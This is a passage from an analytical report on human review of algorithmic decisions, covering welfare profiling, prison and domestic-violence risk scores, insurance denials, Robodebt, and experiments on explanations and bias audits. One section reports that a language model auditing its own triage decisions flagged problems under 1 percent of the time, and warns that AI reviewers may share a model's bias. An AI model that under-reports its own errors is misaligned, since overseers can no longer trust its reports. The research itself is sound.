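Counsellors in Poland changed an unemployed person's profile in 0.58 percent of cases, according to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so ignorance of the option can't explain the low rate. To change a profile, counsellors had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and a message highlighted in green reminded them that the system recorded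 every change. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, reports in *Poland* that staff also lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors. In December 2014, interviews averaged 5.2 minutes, and each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people.

The override rate of 0.58 percent leaves out most of the counsellors' influence on the results, because they had already shaped the score by choosing which answers to enter. One question asked what made it hard for the person to find work, and none of its 22 possible answers covered homelessness or a criminal record. For homeless people, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of self-presentation skills if she thought it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile, whatever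 the automatic score. Counsellors did not always use their influence to correct the software.

Unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and they had no right to appeal their profile. In *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has focused on reviewers' mental limitations and neglected their working conditions. The Polish evidence supports her argument, since a more alert counsellor would still have had only five minutes and would still have seen a warning on the screen.

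Poland's Supreme Audit Office eventually examined the system as a whole, which the counsellors could not do. It found that the profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The rules scored women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the lowest profile. The Constitutional Court ruled on a different ground in 2018, holding that an act of parliament, not the government, should have determined what data the tool used. The government then decided to abolish the profiling by December 2019.

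### Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate risks, including the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Staff interview the prisoner and fill in up to 43 items. The tool then returns a low, medium or high rating, which staff can change. The rating informs decisions about leave and parole.

Jordi Camps, who ran the prison service's rehabilitation work, gave two different figures for how often staff agreed with the tool. *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that he told AlgorithmWatch the final rating matched the tool's in at least 95 percent of cases. Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, reports that Camps told the newspaper El País that staff changed the rating in only 1 percent of cases. Both statements can be true, but neither article gives the number of cases behind them.

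Researchers have compared RisCanvi's ratings, unlike the Polish profiles, with what people went on to do. The data company Dribia audited the tool for the Catalan authorities, and its *Informe Tiresias* (2024) shows that the full version rated 81 percent of the prisoners who reoffended below high risk. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports a figure of 84 percent for people released in 2019, and its results imply that the tool's forecast was wrong for about 28 percent of that group. Staff change between 1 and 5 percent of ratings, so they can't have corrected most of those errors, even if every change was right.

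The staff were not necessarily careless. The tool's cut-offs keep false alarms low, at about 5 percent in the 2019 group, but they also cause it to miss most reoffenders. Many of those reoffenders may have looked low-risk to anyone. Castillo told El País that people who judge the same 43 items do about as well as the tool does. Still, given these figures, 95 percent agreement is not a sign that the ratings are 95 percent accurate.

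Nobody at the prison service was reviewing the tool's outputs for patterns. Camps told AlgorithmWatch that the service had no statistics on how the tool performed for groups such as women or foreigners, because the programme existed to assess individual risk. Dribia later found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, but found that the short screening version made more errors for foreigners when predicting reoffending.

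Some prisoners had no current rating to review, so an override rate does not count them. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

Dribia recommended replacing the model or, failing that, changing its cut-offs, and reporting on accuracy and bias at least every six months. According to Ara, the Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025. In June 2026, Singh and Castillo still described the existing model as in use.

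### Domestic-violence scores in Spain

VioGén, which Spain introduced in 2007, helps the police decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner. An officer enters her answers to a set of questions, and the software returns a level of risk. Officials say that officers accept it about 95 percent of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. The figure may predate both reports, and its repetition may add no new evidence, because AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces a 95 percent figure to a 2014 study.

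AlgorithmWatch also says that officers can raise the score. If they can only raise it, an override can help a woman whose risk the software underestimates, but it cannot correct an overestimate.

The Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. This count doesn't show how often officers should have overridden the score. If most women who report violence receive low ratings, many of the killings will come from that group even when the ratings are informative. Women with high ratings also receive more protection, which may prevent some of the violence the software predicted. To judge the officers, an investigator would need to know what other information they had when they accepted each score, and how often women with similar files came to no harm.

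Eticas had offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit several times since 2018, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas instead audited VioGén from outside, partly by interviewing women the system had assessed. Only 35 percent of them knew their own risk score, and the rest could hardly have told an officer that it was wrong.

The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul in January 2025 after questions about how well the system worked. The police still use VioGén.

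### Denials by the batch

Health insurers in the United States have doctors sign refusals of payment, but a signature can involve little review. For the ProPublica investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) obtained internal records of a system called PxDx. It compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay and set the mismatches aside. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, rejecting more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

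At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can open a patient's file that quickly, so the doctors can't have been reviewing the cases. The speed doesn't show that the denials were wrong, since a simple list may be right about most routine tests. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures and operated after patients had been treated. Patients sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead.

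The other dispute concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. The STAT investigation *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023) reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the model predicted. If that is accurate, the override rate can't show whether staff agreed with the model, because they had a target to meet. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against the company but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. Neither judge's ruling decided whether the reviews were adequate.

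The Minnesota plaintiffs alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of 90 percent, because about nine in ten patients who appealed a denial won. They also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If those figures are right, the success rate is almost no evidence of how often the model was wrong about patients who did not appeal.

The health-policy organisation KFF counted 3.2 million denials of advance approval by private Medicare plans in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 percent of the denials and won, at least in part, 81.7 percent of the time, so about 96 of every 1,000 denials were fully or partly reversed. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from just under 10 percent, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to about 98 percent, if every unchallenged denial was wrong.

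The true figure must lie between those limits, but it can't be determined from appeals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make denials in general look worse than they are. Very ill patients with strong cases, however, may be too weak to pursue them. Some reversals also depend on documents that the original reviewer never saw.

Appeals can even widen a gap between groups. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 people in each of two groups, and everyone who appeals wins. If 30 people appeal in the first group and 10 in the second, 70 wrongful denials remain in the first and 90 in the second.

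### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that searched for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported and sent the affected claimants an online questionnaire. Many claimants had stopped drawing benefits long before and no longer checked their accounts. If no answer came within about ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without any staff member seeing the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

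The often-cited error rates for MiDAS, 93 percent for findings made without staff and 44 percent for those made with staff involvement, come from different stages of the agency's own review. The 93 percent applies to the first 22,427 automatic findings the agency rechecked. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) gives the totals for the whole period up to August 2015.

| Who made the finding of fraud | Cases | Share that were wrong |
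|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some involvement of staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was half as high when staff took part, but cases were not assigned to staff at random. The software could decide alone when a claimant had not replied, so the cases that reached a person probably contained more information, which may explain some of the difference. Staff still took part in nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud, a very poor result for a safeguard however easy or hard the cases were.

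The agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings in August 2015, after claimants had sued and journalists had begun reporting on the findings. It then rechecked the old cases together, which revealed the error rates. The state later refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the person earned that fortnight. From 2015 the government looked for overpayments by comparing the income people had declared with the annual income in their tax records. Where the two did not match, the software spread the annual income evenly across the year.

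Suppose a student earns nothing and draws benefits from July to December, then finds a job and earns 26,000 dollars by the end of June. The calculation spreads that income evenly over 26 fortnights, so it shows her earning 1,000 dollars in every fortnight in which she reported earning nothing. It produces a debt even though she reported everything correctly. The method works only for people whose pay hardly varies, which is seldom true of people who need benefits for part of a year.

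Staff had previously used the tax comparison to choose cases to investigate, and they could ask employers for pay records before they raised a debt. Under the new scheme, the department removed that step and told recipients to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. At the scheme's height, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously handled in a year.

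Many people complained, and some of those who appealed won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard such appeals, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. He and others later made similar rulings. The scheme continued for more than two years because each ruling cancelled one person's debt and was not binding in any other case. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where a loss would have been public, but it chose not to.

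Staff also noticed the fault. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department to warn that the scheme was charging people money they did not owe. She had recognised a pattern behind the individual files, as supporters of human review hope reviewers will. But she had no power to change the calculation, and the people who had that power did not change it.

Deanna Amato's lawsuit ended the scheme. Centrelink had charged her with a debt of 2,754 dollars, and she sued with the help of a legal-aid organisation. The department recalculated the debt at 1.48 dollars, but it had already taken her tax refund, so the court still had something to decide and the department could not quietly settle the case. By then, the government's own senior lawyer had advised that the government could not defend averaging. In November 2019 the department stopped raising debts on averaged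 income alone, and days later it conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt was unlawful. In 2020 the government promised to repay 721 million dollars.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission's hearings revealed that government lawyers had doubted the method's legality before the scheme began. Rechecking a few hundred debts against payslips would have exposed the error within weeks. But officials did not act on the other warnings they had, so better case review probably would not have helped.

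### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person can be held responsible for the failure of a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its designers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. The autopilot had disconnected without warning, and the pilots had to fly by hand, which they had had little practice doing after years of automation.

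Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He concluded that such rules let vendors and agencies shift responsibility onto front-line staff, who can't reliably provide the oversight the rules require. He proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm, and to show that the planned oversight works, before anyone uses it.

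Reviewers may follow a score to protect themselves. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) argues that a Spanish official who overrides VioGén or RisCanvi will take the blame alone if the decision ends badly, while an official who follows the score can point to the protocol. This is hard to reconcile with the article's other claim, that human oversight transfers all the liability to the official who passively approves the output. Both could happen in different cases, but the article relies on documents and legal scholarship, and doesn't count how often Spain has disciplined officials for overriding a score or for approving one.

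The Ontario figures suggest that fear of blame can lead staff to override a score instead of accepting it. Like bail judges, these staff hear more about their lenient mistakes than their harsh ones. A worried official therefore has a reason to raise scores, and nearly all the Ontario overrides raised them. The figures do not prove this explanation, since staff may also have had information that seemed to justify the changes.

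The Robodebt Royal Commission, which could compel witnesses and obtain internal emails, placed responsibility on ministers and senior officials. A journalist or auditor without those powers will usually find it easier to identify the person who signed the decision than to trace responsibility higher up.

### Records of failure

Inquiries start when something has gone badly wrong, not when reviewers catch the errors and the software team fixes them, so their findings can't show how often human review fails. Human judgement proved useful when risk scores on Allegheny County's child-protection hotline were wrong, but this became known only because researchers went back through the records.

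Hindsight also affects how investigators read a file. Once they know that a man killed his wife, they notice the details that pointed to danger, but they may not think to look for the same details in the files of women who came to no harm. Spain's judicial review also covered only killings, so its 98 cases could not include any in which an officer distrusted a low VioGén score, raised it and thereby saved a woman's life.

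## Tests of ways to help reviewers

Colleen Taylor saw what was wrong with Robodebt but had no power to change the calculation. Poland's counsellors could change a person's profile but had about five minutes for each interview. The reviewer of the 200 borderline loan files had time and power, but the evidence was in the other loan files.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that cover failures like these. The person needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects, and epistemic access, enough knowledge to see a risk and what would reduce it. They also need self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. These conditions come from philosophical and legal analysis, not experiments, but they help show what a remedy can achieve.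 Most tested remedies are meant to give reviewers knowledge, which does little for a reviewer who lacks the time or authority to use it.

### Explanations of the model's output

An explanation shows the reviewer which inputs pushed the model towards its answer, in the hope that a reviewer who sees a bad reason will reject the output.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested explanations as a way to help reviewers, using 600 people recruited online. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for every right answer. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, six of which were wrong. Each error followed a stereotype by calling a female professor a teacher or a male teacher a professor. Some participants saw no explanation. Others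 saw highlighted words, either from a model trained on job-related vocabulary, such as "faculty", or from one trained on words that predict gender, such as "wife".

*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that people whose explanations showed gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words. The extra overrides were no more accurate, and accuracy was between 57 and 59 percent in all three groups. Participants who thought the AI least fair overrode 52 percent of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31 percent, but the mix of good and bad overrides was about the same. The explanations changed how readily people overrode the AI, but not how well they could tell its correct recommendations from its wrong ones.

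Without explanations, people mistook 41 percent of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22 percent of the men. Explanations that highlighted gendered words halved this gap to about 10 points, because people made the mistake less often with women and more often with men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. An employer that measured only the gap would count the gendered explanations as a success, though people had not become better at finding mistakes. The two models also gave identical recommendations on these biographies, so nobody could have used the highlighted words to work out which model had the more skewed results.

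Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied a bias that is harder to see. Participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had trained to disadvantage women. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. It used gender itself for some participants and, for others, the applicant's university, a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

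Bar charts showing how much each input influenced the model helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women than those who did not see them. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an explanation may help people rationalise an unfair prediction instead of challenging it.

Extra detail can also make a bad model look better. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), 83 people judged whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, with advice from a model that predicted every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7 percent of the time, while predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

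Some participants saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and the real exam results of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule. People who saw everything agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent in the other two groups. Even in the group with the least information, only 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and nobody in any group worked out the rule completely. This is partly because each person saw only eight candidates.

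### Judging first, training and planted errors

Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's is meant to stop the model from anchoring them. In the heart-sound trial, the one direct test described so far, doctors who judged first did worse once the AI had failed completely. If a neutral reviewer judges the 200 borderline loan files first and keeps to those answers, the model's skew disappears, but only because the model no longer affects the outcome. A reviewer with a skew of their own would replace the model's skew with theirs. Judging first does give the organisation two sets of answers to the same files, which an analyst can compare.

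There is little evidence that training works, and Sterz and colleagues, drawing on Green, note that its benefits look inconsistent. A warning is the simplest kind of training, but the European professionals who learned that their AI used gender and nationality followed it as readily as the fair AI. In the lending experiment by Goyal and colleagues, telling people that the model was biased, without showing them how it reached its predictions, did not make their decisions fairer. Practising on files with known outcomes might help reviewers more, but these experiments did not test it.

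Planted errors are mainly a way to measure reviewers' attention. A manager puts files with known mistakes into the queue and removes them before anyone acts on them. Because the manager knows the right answers, they can measure how often a reviewer catches the mistakes, which the override rate alone doesn't show. Reviewers who expect a planted file may also stay more alert.

In the American hiring experiment, every shortlist included an unqualified candidate as a test of this sort. In the trials where participants passed the test, they still mostly followed the severely biased recommendations. So catching a gross error shows that a reviewer is reading the files, but not that they would notice a skew. The experiment was far too short to show whether planted errors keep people attentive over months of work.

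Testing whether reviewers catch errors equally well for two groups takes many planted files. If reviewers catch 60 percent of wrongful refusals in one group and 40 percent in the other, an employer would need about 97 planted errors per group to detect the difference reliably, by the formula used earlier for selection rates. A reviewer who sees 20 files a day, one in a hundred of them planted, would need nearly four years to review that many. Twenty reviewers could do it in about ten weeks, but the result would describe the team as a whole rather than any one reviewer.

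Planting errors also raises the share of mistakes in the queue above the model's actual error rate. A reviewer who adapts to this will override the model more readily, including when it is right.

### Showing the pattern beside the case

A more direct remedy is to tell people who review individual cases what a review of the model's overall pattern of outputs has found. Halfway through their experiment, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had failed a common test of equal selection rates. Some participants whose model used university as an input also learned which universities were associated with women.

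Where the bias came through the university, participants who had both the charts and this disclosure accepted more women than before, but their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Much of the increase only reversed the harm from the charts. Participants with both recognised the bias better than those with neither, but were no better at correcting it. The disclosure always came in the second half, so practice may also have contributed to the change.

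In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 members of the public made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's racial bias, shown on the screen with every case. The gap between a participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates averaged 27 percentage points without AI, 17 with the recommendations and 11 with the chart added.

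Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Even an unbiased person will do better on one group by luck, but this gap tends to shrink as decisions accumulate. At 60 percent accuracy, chance alone would produce average gaps between the groups of about 28, 20 and 14 points in the three conditions. Daish and colleagues report that, in a simulation they ran beforehand, the unequal numbers had no significant effect, but the gaps they measured are no larger than chance would produce. The bias charts were also generated at random, so they could not have helped anyone tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that displaying the pattern makes decisions fairer.

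### A monitor that invents similar applicants

Software can also check a single case for warning signs by comparing it with hypothetical cases. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) developed a fairness monitor from a technique for detecting cheating software in diesel cars, which kept emissions low only under the exact conditions of the official test. Like that technique, the monitor looks for a small change in the input that causes a suspiciously large change in the output.

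*Taming the AI Monster*, by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, gives the example of an invented university that scores applicants to its computer science PhD programme. The score depends on the rank of the applicant's last university, their grades and a test result. An employee rejects everyone below a threshold unless something looks wrong with the score.

Before using the monitor, someone has to define how to measure the distance between two applicants and between two scores, and how far apart the scores may be for applicants a given distance apart. The monitor then does the following for each applicant.

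1. It makes up a similar applicant and asks the scoring system for that person's score.
2. It subtracts the actual difference between the two scores from the permitted difference. A negative result means that the system has treated two similar people too differently.
3. It keeps changing the invented applicant, in search of the lowest result, until time runs out.
4. It shows the employee the result and the invented applicant who produced it.

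Suppose the rules allow applicants' scores to differ by up to 5 points if their universities are next to each other in the ranking. If a real applicant scores 40 and an invented applicant from the neighbouring university scores 70, the gap is 30 points, and the monitor calculates 5 − 30 = −25. It then divides this by the permitted difference to make cases comparable. The result is −5, which means the gap is six times the limit.

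In the example, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants. Alexa faces rejection because of a low score, yet an invented applicant from the university ranked just below hers would have passed. The employee looks into it and finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, while most at the other university are not. John has an average score, but a similar invented applicant scores much lower. The employee rejects John because his grades and test result are poor. Eugene's score looks too high, but he would have passed anyway.

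When the monitor flags an applicant, it always gives a concrete comparison that anyone can check. The absence of a flag proves little, because the search may have missed a worse comparison. The monitor would also miss some of the most important patterns. If the system lowered scores gradually with a university's rank, staying within the permitted difference at every step, the monitor would flag nobody, even if the rule shut out most applicants of one race. Whoever sets the permitted differences must decide whether a university's rank should count for so much, and Baum and colleagues call choosing suitable rules an open research problem. Alexa, John and Eugene are fictional, so the example explains the method but doesn't show that real staff would use it well.

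### Decisions that change when a trait changes

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (August 2026), Barach proposed a simpler comparison that needs no measure of similarity. For a single decision, the auditor sets the person's protected traits and the known proxies for them to the advantaged group's values, then scores the person again. The difference between the two scores is the person's shift. The method flags the decision if it changes too.

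Barach tried this on US census records, using an income above 50,000 dollars as a proxy for selection by an employer. The audited model used sex, race and age directly, and its selection rate for women was less than a tenth of its rate for men. Of 14,653 decisions, 0.9 percent were rejections that became acceptances on re-scoring. A reviewer who read the 5 percent of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55 percent of these rejections. Reading the same number of files from disadvantaged groups would find only 6 percent.

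This saving matters less than it seems, because Barach defines a harmed applicant as someone whose rejection becomes an acceptance on re-scoring, and an auditor with both scores can list all such applicants without ranking them. The experiment doesn't test whether those people deserved the job or whether reviewers would use the list well. The method also finds only the influence of traits and proxies that someone has named. When Barach reversed all the flagged decisions, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates rose from 0.08 to 0.45, still well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, because inputs such as education and working hours also differ between the sexes.

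Barach adds that a flagging threshold tuned on one set of data transferred poorly to another, but gives no figures. An employer would therefore have to tune the threshold on its own past decisions, after someone had judged which were biased. That takes expertise, and a small firm may have too few flagged cases.

### An auditor with too many cases

Flags help only if someone reads them. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, August 2026) simulated an overloaded auditor in a disaster hospital with too few beds. Language models, not people, assessed the patients, allocated the beds and audited the allocations. Patients came in pairs that were medically identical but differed in one trait, such as nationality or religion, so a different outcome within a pair revealed bias.

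| Auditor's workload | Biased outcomes reviewed | Caught, of those reviewed | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for every case | 100% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Overloaded, first come first served | 65.6% | 85.7% | 56.2% |
| Overloaded, riskiest first | 91.7% | about 86% | 79.2% |

The overloaded auditor judged the cases it reached as well as before, but it reached fewer cases. Ordering the queue by risk recovered about three-quarters of the lost coverage. Cases went to the front if the patient had been refused a bed or the stated reasons mentioned a protected trait.

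This set-up produced only 70 biased pairs in the main experiment, and the improvement in the share of bias caught could be due to chance (p = 0.092). The steady judgement is also the result least likely to carry over to people. A language model doesn't get tired or rush because a queue is long, and Arslan had originally expected judgement to suffer, based on research on human auditors under time pressure. The result on coverage seems more likely to apply to people, because a person can't catch an error in a file they haven't opened. But sorting by stated reasons works only when those reasons reveal the bias, and they might never mention the trait if the model uses a proxy for it.

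### Can AI do the reviewing?

Language models could perhaps replace the human reviewer if they do not tire. When Arslan had a model audit its own decisions, it flagged a problem less than 1 percent of the time, while a separate auditor model flagged between 7 and 62 percent of decisions, depending on which of five policies it was checking. This is a good reason not to let a system review itself, but it doesn't show that the separate auditor was right, since many of its flags may have been false alarms. Adding the auditor also did not make biased outcomes detectably rarer. With it, 6.1 percent of pairs were treated differently, compared with 6.9 percent when one model did everything.

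The separate auditor was another copy of the same model, GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 system that current models far surpass. A newer auditor might catch more, but even a very capable reviewer can miss the same problems as the system it reviews. Two models that learned from the same past decisions may both treat a skew in those decisions as normal, as could have happened with the two admissions models.

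Suppose a model wrongly refuses 50 people in each of two groups, and an AI reviewer catches 80 of the 100 errors. If its misses are spread evenly, ten wrongful refusals remain in each group. If it has learned the same bias as the model, it might catch 48 in one group and 32 in the other, leaving two and 18. The reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors in both cases, but in the second it creates a ninefold gap between the groups where there was none. An organisation would have to measure the share of errors caught in each group to detect that gap.

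An AI reviewer that reads one file at a time is missing the same evidence as a person who reads that way. It could read all 20,000 files, but that would be pattern review, much of which needs only ordinary statistics.

### Testing the reviewer and the model together

None of these remedies works reliably, so an organisation cannot assume that its own version will. Green proposes that agencies show their oversight works before they use an algorithm. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test oversight in their paper on compliance. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that reviewers have had training, know about automation bias and can stop the system. Or the organisation could run an experiment in which its reviewers oversee the system for a set period, and count how many faulty outputs they detect and correct.

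The checklist takes little effort, but an office could satisfy every item on it even if its reviewers caught no errors. The experiment measures whether reviewers catch errors, but it needs people who know how to design one, and its results may not apply in another setting. How often to repeat it is also unclear. Signal detection theory gives one reason to do so after every update. In the earlier calculation, the reviewer had to spoil fewer than 3.2 percent of the good decisions to be useful. If an update cuts the model's error rate from 5 to 2 percent, that limit falls to 1.2 percent. A reviewer who spoils 3 percent would therefore pass the test before the update but do more harm than good after it.

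How well reviewers must perform also depends on their purpose. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and doing better together than either the person or the system would alone. A reviewer who catches most of the model's mistakes but changes even more correct decisions to wrong ones might pass a test that counts only detected errors, but would fail the third standard.

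Fairness is even harder to score. Somebody must choose which rates should be equal across groups and how large a remaining gap to tolerate, and the test needs enough cases from each group to measure those rates. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, firms can't know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

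## Audits of the whole pattern, and what happened when systems were changed

An organisation that can't rely on its reviewers to catch unfairness can look for it in the records and change the model. Auditors have tried this on systems that allocate medical help, tax audits, student grants and welfare checks. Most of their reports use stored data to predict the effect of a change. Far fewer measure what happened to people afterwards, which is the only way to show that a change worked in practice.

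### Sicker patients with the same score

The health-care algorithm in Mullainathan's column helps American hospitals choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital with the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

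At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race, and it accurately predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' need, and an auditor who compared the predictions only with actual costs would have passed the algorithm.

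The study's most quoted figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This comes from a simulation, not from a change made at a hospital. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. They then trained models on the hospital's own data, each with a different target, and these changed the share by less.

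| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether it is less accurate depends on the programme's purpose. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* supports the change with a different measure. On that measure, the difference between Black and white high-risk patients disappeared when chronic conditions replaced costs, but differences remained among lower-risk patients.

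The study also shows that case review in the same system corrected very little of the skew, which a new target could have greatly reduced. Doctors saw information from patients' records and insurance claims before deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2 percent of the people they enrolled were Black. In simulations, picking patients at random within each score level would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.83), while picking those with the worst predicted health within each level would have given 26.9 percent. The doctors had fewer patients to choose from than the simulation assumed, since some were ineligible for administrative reasons.

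The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. They hoped to include the improvement in a later version, but this too was a test on stored data. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* explains that such a test can't show what happens in a hospital, because who ends up in the programme also depends on whether staff can reach patients, whether the patients trust them and whether they share a language.

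Only the manufacturer could change the product for every hospital. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to its parent company, UnitedHealth. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that the company defended the product.

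More than four years later, Obermeyer told a Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). He also testified that it was unclear whether this one was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*. The best public evidence for the repair is still the 2019 test. It shows that people could fix the model (premise 5 of the argument), but it can't show that hospitals received the fixed version or that more Black patients got help.

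### Years returned to people waiting for a kidney

Unlike the health-care case, the kidney case has realised effects. Doctors estimate how well a person's kidneys filter blood with a formula based on creatinine, a waste product. For about two decades, the common formulas multiplied the result for Black patients by a fixed factor, 1.159 in the version published in 2009. American patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 received an estimate of 20.9, and so could not start building up waiting time.

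The race factor was printed in the kidney function formula, so no one needed an audit to find it. People disagreed about whether it was justified. The formula's designers had included it because, in their data, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured kidney function. Critics objected to applying a group average to every individual and using race as a stand-in for whatever caused the difference.

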